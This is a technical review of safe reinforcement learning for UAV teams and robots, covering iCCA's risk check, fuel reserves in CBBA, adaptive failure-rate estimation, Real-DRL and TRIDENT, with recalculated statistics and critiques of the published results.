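The count reflects experience only with the planner's action, so at handover Sarsa's table may contain a good estimate for that action and none for the others. If the table started at zero and the planner's action has earned points, its entry is the highest, so Sarsa keeps choosing it except in the 10% of steps when it explores. If the planner's action has lost points, an untried action ranks first. Sarsa's first independent decision is then to take an action it has no data on, and the check has to catch it if it's dangerous.

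This loop also lacks the virtual reward. When the check rejects a proposed action, the UAVs take a different one, and Sarsa updates the entry for the action taken. The entry for the rejected action doesn't change, so Sarsa may propose it again on the next visit to that state. However, the loop is more general because it works with any learner that updates after each step.

### The risk check

Someone first has to define the constrained states, which in UAV 7-2 means any state with a UAV out of fuel or late back to base. The check then simulates the proposal:

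1. Start from the current state and apply the learner's proposed action in the mission model.
2. From then on, apply the planner's action at every step.
3. Stop when the team enters a constrained state, when the mission ends, or after $H$ steps.
4. Repeat this $M$ times and calculate the share of simulations that ended in a constrained state.

If $c_i$ is 1 when simulation $i$ fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated risk is

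$$\hat p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i,$$

and the action passes if $\hat p < \varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ is the risk threshold, not the exploration rate.) $H$ should reach the end of the mission. A UAV that has flown past the point of no return can stay in the air for several more steps, and a simulation that stops before it crashes would count as a success.

The check is useful because it follows the planner after the first action. It therefore tests whether the team can still get home if the planner takes over immediately afterwards, as the fallback requires. The learner's future mistakes don't count against the current action, since each later action will get its own check.

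The number of simulations strongly affects which actions pass the check. Geramifard and colleagues used five simulations and a threshold of 20% in their later tests, in which the model adapts. One failure in five gives an estimate of exactly 20%, which is not below the threshold, so an action passes only if no simulation fails. An action whose true risk under the model is $p$ therefore passes with probability $(1-p)^5$. The table compares this with larger numbers of simulations at the same threshold.

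| True risk of the action | Passes with 5 simulations | Passes with 20 | Passes with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 98% | almost always |
| 10% | 59% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 33% | 41% | 46% |
| 30% | 17% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | almost never |

Five simulations are too few to enforce a 20% risk limit. The check rejects nearly a quarter of actions with a 5% risk and accepts one in six with a 30% risk. With 100 simulations, it judges both kinds correctly almost every time, but it needs twenty times as much computation at every step. It still accepts actions right at the threshold about half the time, which does little harm because the designer presumably doesn't mind much whether they are accepted or rejected.

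Sampling errors affect the two loops differently. The Sarsa loop can propose a rejected action again, and each proposal gets a new set of simulations, so an action with a 50% risk has an even chance of passing at least once in 22 proposals. The actor-critic loop prevents this because it normally stops proposing an action after one rejection. With a markdown of 100, however, it would also almost permanently drop 23% of the actions whose risk is 5%. A smaller markdown would let it propose them again. The researchers tried values of 1, 10 and 100 in 2011.

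Another weakness is that the loop never checks the planner's own action. Geramifard and colleagues assume that the planner is safe in every state according to the model, so any risk the simulations find must come from the learner's proposal. If that assumption is wrong, the learner's proposal in some state might carry a 22% risk and the planner's action 25%. With a 20% limit, an accurate check would reject the proposal, and the team would fly the more dangerous action. Simulating both actions and comparing their risks would avoid this, but would take twice the computation.

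### A faster test for fuel

If movement and fuel use are certain in the model, every simulation of a proposal gives the same result, and one is enough. Geramifard and colleagues replaced even that one with a lookup. Before training, they used the Floyd–Warshall algorithm to calculate the shortest path between every pair of nodes. An action then passes if it leaves each UAV with enough fuel for the shortest way home:

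$$f_i' \ge d(l_i', \text{base}) \quad \text{for every UAV } i,$$

where $l_i'$ and $f_i'$ are its position and fuel after the action and $d$ is the number of edges. In other words, no UAV's spare fuel may fall below zero.

The researchers report that this test gives the same results as the simulations. As they describe it, however, the test covers only fuel, and a mission also fails if a UAV is late. In the eight-step mission, a UAV with eight units of fuel could wait at the base for five steps, which burns nothing, and then fly two edges out. It would have six units of fuel left but only one time step. To cover both limits, the test must also require at least $d(l_i', \text{base})$ remaining steps.

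The test passes an action that leaves no fuel to spare. This is correct if every move succeeds. But if moves fail 5% of the time, a UAV two edges out with two units of fuel has a risk of about 10%, and the test still rates it as zero.

### Results when movement is certain

In the original UAV 7-2 mission, only the rewards were random. Redding and colleagues also ran UAV 10-2, the ten-node mission with two UAVs, which lasts eleven steps. They trained each learner for 100,000 steps and repeated this 60 times for UAV 7-2 and 30 times for UAV 10-2. CBBA's averages come from 10,000 missions.

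| Method | UAV 7-2: mean return | UAV 10-2: mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 635 | not computed |
| iCCA with actor-critic | 567 ± 25 | 993 ± 32 |
| CBBA | 507 ± 2 | 884 ± 1 |
| Actor-critic alone | 245 ± 77 | −428 ± 79 |

The figures label these errors as standard errors, but the text describes them as 90% intervals in the 2010 paper and 95% intervals in the longer one. Even if they are standard errors, the least favourable reading, iCCA's lead over CBBA is 2.4 standard errors in the smaller mission and 3.4 in the larger one, so the improvement is probably real.

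iCCA improves on CBBA by 12% in both missions. In UAV 7-2, this closes nearly half of the gap between CBBA and the exact solution. In UAV 10-2, iCCA was already ahead of CBBA after 10,000 steps, or roughly 900 missions. This is encouraging because even 100,000 steps can visit only a tiny fraction of the 9 billion state-action pairs. A learner that starts from the plan can concentrate on the small fraction of pairs near that plan.

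In UAV 10-2, the actor-critic learner on its own did worse than leaving both UAVs at the base would have. A team that never takes off has a return of zero, because a UAV at the base burns no fuel and cannot fail the mission.

### Results when moves can fail

The 2011 version of UAV 7-2 is a more demanding test because moves fail 5% of the time and neither the planner nor the risk check accounts for these failures. Geramifard and colleagues again trained each learner 60 times for 100,000 steps. The highest possible average return was 749.

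| Method | Mean return | Test missions that crashed | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic alone | −139 ± 35 | 56 of 60 | 93% |
| Sarsa alone | −145 ± 38 | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| CBBA | 451 ± 4 | 2,627 of 10,000 | 26% |
| iCCA with actor-critic | 518 ± 44 | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| iCCA with Sarsa | 585 ± 44 | 11 of 60 | 18% |

The researchers reported rates rather than counts, but the counts can be calculated from them because the reported errors are exactly the standard errors that one test mission per training run would give, and the researchers' slides also mention 60 test episodes.

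Sixty missions are enough to show that iCCA crashes much less often than a learner on its own, but not that it crashes less often than CBBA. With 11 crashes in 60 missions, iCCA's true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%, which includes CBBA's 26%.

The papers describe the same reduction in several ways. The abstract of the 2011 paper claims an "8% reduction in risk", which means eight percentage points, because the crash rate fell from 26.3% with CBBA to 18.3%. Relative to CBBA's crash rate, the reduction is 30%.

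The longer paper by Geramifard and colleagues, on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that iCCA with Sarsa cut the crash rate by 67% against Sarsa and 6% against CBBA. The 6% also seems to be in percentage points, because the 2011 results include a second, smaller sample of CBBA missions with a crash rate of 24.0%, which is 5.7 points above the 18.3% for iCCA with Sarsa. The two papers probably report the same reduction, measured against different samples of CBBA missions. The longer paper adds that its reduction against CBBA was not statistically significant, and the eight-point reduction isn't either.

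The 67% must also be in percentage points. A relative cut of 67% from a crash rate of about 90% would leave about 30%, which is higher than CBBA's rate, so iCCA could not also have improved on CBBA. Subtracting 67 points leaves about 23%. This still doesn't quite match the 2011 results, where Sarsa and iCCA with Sarsa differ by 73 points.

The evidence that iCCA earns a higher return is stronger. With Sarsa, it earned 134 points more than CBBA, a difference of three standard errors. Its crash rate was eight percentage points lower, and each crash carries an 800-point penalty, so fewer crashes account for about 64 of those points. The rest come from the targets. With the actor-critic learner, the gain of 67 points is only 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance.

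The "optimality" percentages in this experiment can be misleading because they place each return on a scale from the worst possible value, −816, to the best, 749. iCCA with Sarsa reaches 90% and CBBA 82%, but Sarsa alone gets 43% despite crashing in nine out of ten missions, and a team that stayed at the base would get 52%. These percentages also can't be compared with those for the original mission, which were the return divided by the optimum.

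### Was the learning itself safe?

These crash rates all describe the system after training. To score a learner, the researchers paused its exploration and ran the policy with the highest preferences or values. For iCCA, the risk check and the fallback plan stayed on during tests, as they would in use. None of the three papers reports how many crashes happened during training, although the longer one has "safe learning" in its title and gives lower risk during learning as one of the main reasons for using iCCA.

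For the original UAV 7-2, the claim is plausible even without a count. The risk check had an exact model of movement and fuel use, so it could reject every action that left a UAV unable to return. As long as CBBA brings the UAVs back whenever it can, no training mission should crash. But this depends on the check having a perfect model, so it is little evidence of how safe the system would be without one.

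When moves could fail, CBBA crashed in 26% of missions and the trained hybrids in 18 to 20%. If the crash rate during training was between these, 10,000 training missions would have produced 1,800 to 2,600 crashes, and the learner's exploration could have added more. Sarsa alone would have crashed about 9,000 times. By this rough estimate, iCCA prevents most of the crashes, but training it would still cause far too many to use real aircraft.

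The windy grid GridWorld-1 shows why the check can't prevent the rest. There too, the model used by the planner and the check had no wind. The check can stop a UAV from steering into a forbidden cell, but when the UAV is next to one, the wind still pushes it in on 7.5% of moves, and the check rates those moves as safe. Over 60 runs, iCCA with actor-critic overtook the planner after 6,000 steps by flying further from the forbidden cells. The actor-critic learner on its own had not overtaken the planner by the end of training, at 10,000 steps. So the learner can reduce a risk that is missing from the model, but it learns about that risk by losing UAVs.

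Choosing the settings with real drones would also mean losing aircraft. For every method and mission, the researchers tried nine combinations of learning-rate settings and kept the best. iCCA with Sarsa also had three possible values of $K$, which makes 27 versions to train if they tried every combination. An operator would have to choose the settings in a simulator, and they might not suit the real mission.

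### What the planner's head start contributes

iCCA differs from the pure learners in two ways. The pure actor-critic learner had no plan in its preference table, Sarsa on its own had no early guidance from the planner, and neither had a risk check. The gap between 245 and 567 points in UAV 7-2 could therefore come mostly from the planner's early guidance, mostly from the risk check, or from both together.

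Two further experiments would separate the effects of the initial plan and the risk check. One would test an actor-critic learner that starts from the plan but has no check, and the other would test a learner that has the check but starts from scratch. The MIT papers include neither. An operator who already has a good planner would want the first result, because if starting from the plan gives most of the benefit, a cruder check that needs less computation might be enough.

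The settings that worked best do offer a hint. The learning rate in each mission was

$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,\frac{N_0+1}{N_0 + (\text{mission number})^{1.1}}.$$

For UAV 7-2, Redding and colleagues got the best results from iCCA with $\alpha_0 = 0.01$ and $N_0 = 100$, and from the pure learner with $\alpha_0 = 0.1$ and $N_0 = 1{,}000{,}000$. iCCA's learning rate started ten times lower than the pure learner's and fell faster, so that by the end of training it was around 3,000 times lower. iCCA did best when it learned slowly and then almost stopped learning, which suggests that staying close to the plan was a large part of its success.

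That would also explain why the improvement over CBBA is modest, because the learner mostly adjusts a plan that is already good. If the best policy were very different from the plan, a learner with these settings might never find it.

### Real-DRL: a teacher that overrides a learner on a real robot

All the iCCA results above come from simulation. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), a recent system with a similar design, has learned on real hardware, though on a four-legged robot rather than a drone. It joins a neural-network learner, the "student", to a controller based on a physical model of the robot, the "teacher". A third component, the "trigger", switches control between them. The design builds on Simplex, an older approach in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex, untrusted one.

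The trigger monitors the robot's state instead of testing each proposed action. The designer sets safety limits, for example on the body's height and speed, and a narrower set inside them. The student acts freely while the robot is within the narrower limits. When the robot reaches them, the teacher takes over and steers it back inside. If the true limit on some deviation is 10 centimetres and the narrower one is 6, the teacher has 4 centimetres to respond, which allows for delays in sensing, computing and moving.

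When the teacher takes over, it updates its physical model from the latest sensor readings and computes a new control rule for that situation. Mao and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the robot within the true limits and returns it to the narrower limits, as long as the model's error stays below a known bound. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the error will stay below this bound in unpredictable surroundings, so they add a mechanism that estimates the error during operation and compensates when it grows too large.

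The student also learns from the teacher's corrections. One memory stores the student's own experience and another stores what happened while the teacher was in control, and each training batch draws on both. The closer the robot is to its limits, the more of the batch comes from the teacher. In the simplest setting, two of the five examples in a batch come from the teacher when a safety score is 0.4, and all five do when it reaches 1. Near-accidents are rare, so a learner that samples its memory at random seldom practises recovering from them. Choosing batches this way deals with that problem, which iCCA does not address.

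For the hardware test, the researchers trained the student in a simulator, then let it continue learning on the robot in 15-second episodes. They switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20 to check what the student had learned. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of practice, the student kept the robot within its safety limits without help. With the teacher on, the system also coped with kicks, a side push and a sudden load of about 4 pounds on the robot's back. Phy-DRL, a competing method also trained in the simulator, broke the safety limits on the same robot.

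The evidence for these results is videos and plots of the robot's height and speed. Mao and colleagues don't report the number of violations over repeated trials, so the test shows that safe learning on a real robot is possible but not how reliably it works.

Real-DRL was tested after 4,500 training episodes on a simulated outdoor course with uneven ground and ice. The robot reached all four waypoints in 45.3 seconds without falling or colliding. The teacher alone also succeeded but took 55.5 seconds and used 23% more energy. With each of four other safe-learning methods, the robot fell or hit something. As with iCCA and CBBA, the learner improved on a safe but limited controller, although the results seem to describe a single run of each method.

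In a third test, balancing a pole on a simulated cart, the researchers recorded how often the teacher had to step in over 100 training episodes. It rarely did after episode 50. A drone team could keep the same record by logging every proposal that the risk check rejects. A fall in rejections would suggest that the learner is becoming safer, without anyone switching off the check to find out. The log wouldn't reveal dangers that the check misses.

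A trigger like this can replace iCCA's risk check for fuel only if the designer chooses the right quantity to monitor. A robot that leans too far can recover within a fraction of a second, but no controller can put fuel back in a tank. The trigger would have to monitor spare fuel and hand control to the planner while spare fuel is still positive. If moves never fail, triggering at one unit leaves the UAV enough fuel to get home. Triggering at zero can be too late, because a single outward move takes spare fuel from one unit to minus one.

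## Planning with a wrong model: fuel reserves, adaptation and their limits

When moves can fail, a UAV needs more fuel than the shortest way home requires. The simplest protection is a reserve of fuel that the planner doesn't count when it assigns tasks. A reserve helps even if nobody knows the exact failure rate, but it puts distant targets out of reach. A team can also measure the failure rate in flight and correct the mission model. The MIT group added this ability to iCCA in 2011.

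### How large a reserve should be

Suppose a UAV is three edges from base and each move fails with probability $q$, burning one unit of fuel without moving the aircraft. With $n$ spare units the UAV can make $3+n$ attempts, and it gets home if at least three succeed. The chance that it runs out of fuel is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{3+n}{k}(1-q)^k\,q^{\,3+n-k}.$$

| Spare fuel | 5% of moves fail | 20% fail | 40% fail |
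|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 14% | 49% | 78% |
| 1 unit | 1.4% | 18% | 52% |
| 2 units | 0.12% | 5.8% | 32% |
| 3 units | 0.01% | 1.7% | 18% |

At a 5% failure rate, each spare unit cuts the risk by a factor of ten or more, but at 40%, three spare units still leave a risk of 18%. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If a steady headwind stops one attempt, it will probably stop the next one too, so a reserve protects less than the table suggests.

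The MIT group built a reserve into a version of CBBA that they call conservative. In Geramifard, Redding and colleagues (2012), the reserve equals the diameter of the map, which is the number of edges between the two nodes that are furthest apart. For UAV 7-2 this is three. At every step, conservative CBBA does the following:

1. Subtract three units from each UAV's current fuel.
2. Run CBBA with the reduced amounts.
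3. If every UAV has a plan that brings it back to base, use these plans.
4. Otherwise, give one unit back to each UAV without a feasible plan, up to the fuel it really has, and run CBBA again.

The fourth step lets a UAV use its reserve to get home. For example, a UAV two edges out with four units of fuel has only one unit left after the subtraction, which is too little to return. It gets one unit back from the reserve, so it can plan its flight to base.

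As written, the same step also seems to release the reserve before take-off. The UAV with five units has two left for planning, enough for one edge out and back. If it can't get a target that close, its plan is empty, so the step returns reserve fuel until the UAV can reach a target two edges away. It then takes off with only one spare unit. An operator who wants a firm minimum should allow the fourth step only for UAVs already in the air. The printed pseudocode never leaves its loop once every UAV has all its fuel back, so an implementation has to add an exit at that point.

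This reserve depends on the size of the map, not on how often moves fail. With a 5% failure rate and a risk limit of 2%, one spare unit would be enough for a UAV three edges out. Holding back three units makes the UAV much safer than the limit requires, but reduces the smaller UAV's range from two edges to one.

### Correcting the failure rate in flight

Choosing a smaller reserve requires a good estimate of the failure rate. Redding, Bethke and colleagues warn in *Active Learning in Persistent Surveillance UAV Missions* that plans for UAV teams can be extremely sensitive to small errors in such estimates. For instance, one spare unit of fuel leaves a 1.4% risk of running out if 5% of moves fail, but an 18% risk if 20% do.

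The adaptive version of iCCA, described in *Model Estimation Within Planning and Learning*, therefore updates the mission model during training. The planner and the risk check share this model. Adaptive iCCA uses the Sarsa loop, in which the learner gradually takes over from the planner in familiar states, and adds three operations after each action:

1. Update the estimated failure rate.
2. If the model has changed by more than a set amount since the last plan, run the planner again.
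3. If the planner's policy has changed, reset all the familiarity counts to zero.

Replanning ensures that the planner and the check use the same model. Without it, the check could reject a proposal under the new model, and the UAVs would instead carry out an action that was safe only under the old one. Resetting the counts returns control to the planner in every state, so the learner observes the results of the new plan before it proposes changes. The learner keeps its table of values.

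The estimate starts at 40% and gives this starting value the weight of 100 observed moves:

$$\hat q = \frac{0.4\times 100 + \text{failed moves}}{100 + \text{all moves}}.$$

The papers print the full weight of 100 in the numerator, which would make the estimate start at 100% instead of the stated 40%. If it starts at 40% and 5% of moves fail, the estimate should fall below 25% after about 75 moves. Adaptive iCCA then switches from conservative CBBA to an aggressive version that plans with all the fuel.

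This adjustment is crude because CBBA plans as if every move will succeed. It can't use a failure rate of 5%, so the switch simply cuts the reserve from three units to none. Only the risk check uses the estimated rate. A reserve of one unit would be an obvious compromise, but Geramifard and colleagues tested only three and zero.

They also let the system switch plans immediately. An estimate close to 25% can cross that threshold several times, and each crossing resets the learner's counts. The system would have less of this problem if it became aggressive only when the estimate fell below 25%, and conservative again only when it rose above 30%.

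The first test was GridWorld-2, a grid with two possible goals where wind disturbs 20% of moves. The conservative plan takes a long, safe path to one goal, while the aggressive plan passes close to a danger zone on the way to the other. Adaptive iCCA learned faster because it had a better model, and did as well after 4,000 steps as Sarsa and fixed-model iCCA did after 8,000. All three eventually reached the same return, which was higher than that of either plan.

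### Results in UAV 7-2

The main test used the version of UAV 7-2 in which 5% of moves fail. Fixed-model iCCA kept the 40% estimate and conservative CBBA throughout. Geramifard and colleagues trained each learner 100 times for 100,000 steps and ran each planner in 10,000 simulated missions. The best possible mean return was 749.

| Method | Mean return | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative CBBA | 358 ± 1 | 0.2% |
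| Aggressive CBBA | 452 ± 4 | 26% |
| iCCA with a fixed model | 468 ± 35 | 24% |
| Adaptive iCCA | 574 ± 34 | 20% |
| Sarsa alone | 16 ± 35 | 84% |

These values come from the chart data stored in the file of the longer iCCA paper. They mostly agree with the paper's text, which gives crash rates of "more than 80%" for Sarsa, 25% for aggressive CBBA and close to 20% for adaptive iCCA, and describes crashes under conservative CBBA as rare. It also gives adaptive iCCA's earnings as 22% higher than the next best method's, which matches 574 against 468 in the data. The only noticeable difference is in the crash rate for fixed-model iCCA, which is "around 20%" in the text and 24% in the data.

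If one UAV turns for home three edges out and the other turns back two edges out, both without spare fuel, the chance of losing at least one is 23%, close to the actual crash rate of aggressive CBBA. Holding back three units of fuel almost eliminated crashes, but it also reduced the points earned before crash penalties. Without those penalties, aggressive CBBA would have averaged about 661 points and conservative CBBA only 359.

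Adaptive iCCA earned 122 more points than aggressive CBBA, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors, so this improvement is very probably real. Its lower crash rate is less certain. The reported errors are consistent with one test mission per training run, and 20 crashes in 100 missions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 13% to 29%.

It is harder to judge how much of the improvement came from adapting the model. In the 2011 experiment by Geramifard and colleagues on the same mission, iCCA with Sarsa used a fixed model that assumed moves never fail. It earned 585 points and crashed in 18% of test missions, about the same as adaptive iCCA. Adaptation therefore helped the system recover from a model that was far too pessimistic, but it didn't clearly do better than a fixed model that was slightly too optimistic. Adaptation is still useful because an operator seldom knows in advance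 which way the model is wrong.

The 24% crash rate of fixed-model iCCA is also puzzling. Its check assumed that 40% of moves fail, so it should have rejected almost anything dangerous. For a UAV two edges from base with two units of fuel, the check would estimate a risk of 64%, although the true risk is just 10%. A proposal leading to this state would pass all five simulations only 0.6% of the time. The papers do not explain why a system with such a cautious check crashed about as often as aggressive CBBA. Without an explanation, the gap between fixed and adaptive iCCA is weak evidence that adaptation helps.

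### How expensive a crash would have to be

Adaptive iCCA scored higher than conservative CBBA by taking more risk. It gained 216 points per mission after penalties, but crashed in 20% of missions, compared with 0.2% for conservative CBBA. Whether this is an improvement depends on the crash penalty, which was 800 points.

Suppose the policies stay the same and the cost of a crash changes from 800 to $C$. The two mean returns are then equal when

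$$574 - 0.20\,(C-800) = 358 - 0.002\,(C-800),$$

$$C = 800 + \frac{216}{0.198} \approx 1{,}890.$$

Conservative CBBA is the better choice if the penalty for a crash is more than about 1,890 points. All the targets on the map are worth 800 points together, so adaptive iCCA is better only if the operator values an aircraft at less than about 2.4 times that total. That might be true of cheap drones on an urgent search, but it is unlikely to be true of expensive aircraft on a routine survey.

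The break-even penalty is uncertain because the crash rate is uncertain. If adaptive iCCA earned the same points at the targets, the break-even penalty would be about 1,300 at a true crash rate of 29% and about 2,900 at 13%. The calculation applies only to the policies the researchers tested, because a learner trained with a higher penalty might find a safer policy.

The break-even cost is about 1,260 for fixed-model iCCA and about 1,170 for aggressive CBBA, both lower than adaptive iCCA's. On the measured averages, adaptive iCCA is therefore the best of the three for any operator willing to accept frequent crashes.

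Geramifard and colleagues note that the 20% crash rate matches the risk level they allowed. But that level applies to each action, not to the whole mission, so the match is partly a coincidence. They also report no results for other risk levels, so we can't tell how much a stricter one would reduce the return.

With five simulations, a stricter limit would have changed nothing, because the 20% limit already rejects an action if a single simulation fails. Geramifard, Redding and colleagues (2011) describe the check this way in a workshop paper with the same title. An operator who wants fewer crashes has to run more simulations. If a single failure still rejects an action, an action with a 5% risk would pass about 77% of the time with five simulations and about 5% of the time with 59.

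### When the check rejects good actions

The check can also be too strict. Because it follows each proposal with the planner's own actions, a dangerous planner makes every proposal look dangerous. Geramifard and colleagues warn that the planner's policy must always pass the check. Otherwise the check rejects most proposals, and the system does little more than follow the planner.

Their own UAV experiment does not seem to meet this condition. Once the estimated failure rate is close to 5%, the check simulates each proposal followed by aggressive CBBA, which crashes in 26% of missions. At take-off, a proposal as safe as the planner's action would therefore pass all five simulations only 22% of the time. When the proposal fails, the UAVs carry out the planner's action, which is no safer. Keeping conservative CBBA for the simulations and the fallback would probably solve this, even if the learner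 started from the aggressive plan.

More data cannot correct a model with the wrong structure. GridWorld-3 has the same layout as GridWorld-2, but wind blows only in certain cells. The cells near the danger zone are calm, and the best path runs safely past it. Adaptive iCCA applies a single wind estimate to the whole grid, including these calm cells, so the check blocks the best path however often the UAV flies elsewhere.

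The papers discuss only this overcautious error, but for a drone team, underestimating risk is worse. Suppose 90% of a team's moves are over calm ground, where 2% fail, and 10% are over a windy ridge, where 32% fail. A single estimate for all moves will converge to the average failure rate, 5%. Suppose a UAV then considers a move that would leave it two ridge edges from home with two units of fuel. The true risk that it won't get home is 54%, but the check estimates 10% and allows the move 60% of the time.

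### Switching the check off

To deal with GridWorld-3, Geramifard and colleagues suggest that the learner's proposals in a state should no longer be checked once the familiarity count for that state passes a threshold. They reason that a learner with some random exploration will, given unlimited time, visit every state and try every action infinitely often. Every count then passes the threshold and all checking stops, leaving only Sarsa, which converges to the best policy under certain conditions.

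The 2011 workshop paper claims that the method will reach the same solution as Sarsa. The later papers present convergence to the best policy only as a conjecture, and none of them tests it.

Even a convergence proof would be of limited use to someone flying real aircraft. Like REDA's proof, it would assume that the team tries every action infinitely often, including the fatal ones. The best policy is only the one with the highest return at an 800-point penalty, and it may still crash often. The proof would also not show how many UAVs the team loses before it learns that policy. After 100,000 steps, Sarsa without a check was still crashing in 84% of missions.

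The familiarity count is also a poor measure of whether the check is still needed, because it reflects experience only with the planner's action. After ten safe flights home from a node, the count could switch off the check just before the learner first tries flying further out.

The other remedy in these papers is to judge the learner's policy from recorded flights instead of the faulty model. Importance sampling, the standard method, gives more weight to recorded flights in which the UAVs did what the learner would have done. It usually needs far too much data, so Geramifard and colleagues suggest two ways to get more out of the data. One is to join parts of different flights that pass through the same state, which is valid under the Markov assumption that only the current state affects what follows.

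The other is a control variate, which uses the faulty model to correct for luck in a small sample. If $x$ is the return from the recorded data, $y$ is a related quantity from the model, and $B$ is the known average of $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[x] = \mathbb{E}\big[x - \alpha\,(y - B)\big].$$

For example, suppose a few recorded flights average 400 points. The model predicts an average of 350 under the conditions of those flights and 300 over all conditions. The recorded flights were probably luckier than usual, and with $\alpha = 1$ the corrected estimate is $400 - (350 - 300) = 350$. The model can be wrong about the average return and still help, as long as its predictions rise and fall with the real results. If the correlation is 0.9, the best choice of $\alpha$ removes 81% of the variance.

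This is better than switching off the check because it requires evidence about the learner's policy. But it can't evaluate actions that no UAV has taken, and the check prevents the team from taking the actions that need evaluating. The proposal also estimates reward, while a safety decision would need the same calculation for the probability of a crash. Geramifard and colleagues left both remedies to future work.

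### Learning where and when moves fail

A more direct solution to GridWorld-3 is a model in which the failure rate can differ from place to place. Estimating a separate rate for every state needs far too much data. *Adaptive Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Models*, later work at MIT by Geramifard, Chowdhary and colleagues, starts with a simple model and adds features as observations come in. A feature is a yes-or-no property of the state, such as "the UAV is over the ridge".

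Ure, Chowdhary and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Learning for Planning Under Uncertainty Problems with Heterogeneous Teams*, extend this to teams in which the aircraft differ. Each UAV estimates the probability of an event, such as extra fuel use or a sensor failure, by adding up the weights of the features that apply:

$$p(s) \approx \theta^{\top}\phi(s).$$

Here $\phi(s)$ lists which features are present in state $s$, and $\theta$ contains their weights. The ridge example needs only two features, one that is always present with a weight of 0.02 and one for being over the ridge with a weight of 0.30. The model then predicts a failure rate of 2% over calm ground and 32% over the ridge, and the risk check would reject the dangerous move almost every time.

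The example mission is a continuous search in which UAVs track targets far from base. Each UAV starts with ten units of fuel and normally burns one per action, but sometimes two. A UAV's sensor and actuators can also fail, and one UAV must stay in position to relay messages to the base. Fuel use may depend on where a UAV is and how hard it has to chase a target, so a single rate for the whole mission would be misleading.

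Each UAV learns its own model and broadcasts only the features with the largest weights, up to a limit that suits the radio link. A UAV can therefore learn from a team-mate that the ridge matters before it has flown there much itself. But Ure and colleagues note that sharing can make a mixed team perform worse, because a feature that matters for one aircraft may be irrelevant to another. They tested the method in simulation and in flight experiments with a ten-UAV team, partly real and partly virtual. They report that the method can outperform planners that ignore differences between the aircraft.

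Learning a model can also be much safer than learning a policy. Measuring a failure rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 observations, as it does for a crash rate, but each observation is a single move instead of a whole mission. If the team flies about seven moves per mission under conservative CBBA, it needs roughly 260 missions, and at a crash rate of 0.2% the expected loss is half an aircraft. The learners in the UAV experiment trained for about 10,000 missions. An operator could therefore measure the failure rate on cautious flights, put it into a simulator and train the learner there.

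A more detailed model requires more flights. Measuring ten areas separately to the same accuracy would take ten times as many moves, or about 2,600 missions and five lost aircraft. Cautious flights also stay close to base, so they provide no data on the distant edges, where a wrong estimate is most dangerous. Active learning, which Redding, Bethke and colleagues use to learn a model faster, could direct flights to where data are missing. The safest way would be to measure one new edge at a time with plenty of spare fuel, since a failed move then wastes only one unit of fuel.

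## Keeping UAVs apart while they carry out the plan

An assignment that correctly accounts for fuel and failure rates can still make two UAVs collide. Suppose two routes cross 600 metres from the first UAV's starting point. At 10 metres per second, the first UAV reaches the crossing after 60 seconds. The plan has the second UAV arrive 15 seconds later, when the first is 150 metres past the crossing. If a headwind slows the first UAV to 8 metres per second, it takes 75 seconds and both arrive at the same time. A planner that reruns every few minutes may not detect the conflict in time.

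Flight control has to keep the UAVs apart, and there are four main ways to do it. The designer can train the UAVs to keep their distance, or the controller can correct each command with a barrier function, search for a safe sequence of commands, or switch to a prepared manoeuvre when the UAVs get too close.

### Training with constraint multipliers

UAVs can learn to stay apart if training counts close encounters as a cost, for example 1 for every step that two UAVs spend less than a metre apart. In a constrained Markov decision process, a multiplier can then limit this cost as it would limit crashes. After training, the UAVs fly on the learned policy alone, which takes no extra computation in flight but leaves nothing to stop an unsafe command.

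*TRIDENT* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such learners on four simulated UAVs that handle computing jobs for people on the ground. MAPPO, a common learner for teams, had a total violation score of 28.7. A version with multipliers scored 10.0 but earned a somewhat lower reward.

With a multiplier, the team can still break the limit during training. TRIDENT, the researchers' own method, replaces it with a condition on every policy update:

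$$\mathbb{E}[L(s')] - L(s) \le -\alpha\,\big(L(s)-d\big).$$

Here $L(s)$ is the estimated future cost from state $s$, $d$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 by default, so any excess over the limit must shrink by an average of at least 10% per step. If the estimate is 20 and the limit is 10, the next state's estimate must average 19 or less, and the one after that 18.1 or less. TRIDENT scored 1.4, and replacing this condition with an ordinary multiplier raised the score to 8.3.

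When no small change to the policy satisfies every limit, MACPO, an earlier safe learner for teams, keeps the old policy and may repeat an unsafe action. TRIDENT instead changes the policy in whatever direction reduces the violations, and without this step its score rose to 3.9. Its safety proof only limits how fast violations add up. The bound on their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, so four times as many updates can double it.

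Meng and colleagues also trained larger teams. MADDPG, in the table below, is a standard team learner without safety constraints.

| Total violation score | 4 UAVs | 8 UAVs | 16 UAVs | 32 UAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 31 | 74 | 186 | 453 |
| MACPO | 5.9 | 11.4 | 24.7 | 58.3 |
| TRIDENT | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 12.4 |

As the team grew eightfold, from 4 to 32 UAVs, MADDPG's score grew almost fifteenfold and TRIDENT's about ninefold. These scores don't count collisions. The constraints in this test are an energy budget and a minimum coverage of the ground, and separation between UAVs appears only in the paper's opening example. Each UAV has its own energy budget, so a roughly proportional rise in the score is unsurprising. Close encounters could rise faster because they involve pairs of UAVs, and the number of pairs grows 83-fold, from 6 to 496.

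The unit is also unclear. With four UAVs, MADDPG's score of 31 is the sum of two percentages, 18.7% for energy and 12.3% for coverage. Two percentages can't add up to 453, and Meng and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the totals for larger teams.

According to the abstract, TRIDENT cut "training-time violations" by 95.5% compared with MADDPG and 76.3% compared with MACPO, and both figures match the four-UAV column. However, the tables also don't show whether the UAV scores come from training or testing, so it would be unsafe to use them to estimate how many aircraft a team might lose in training.

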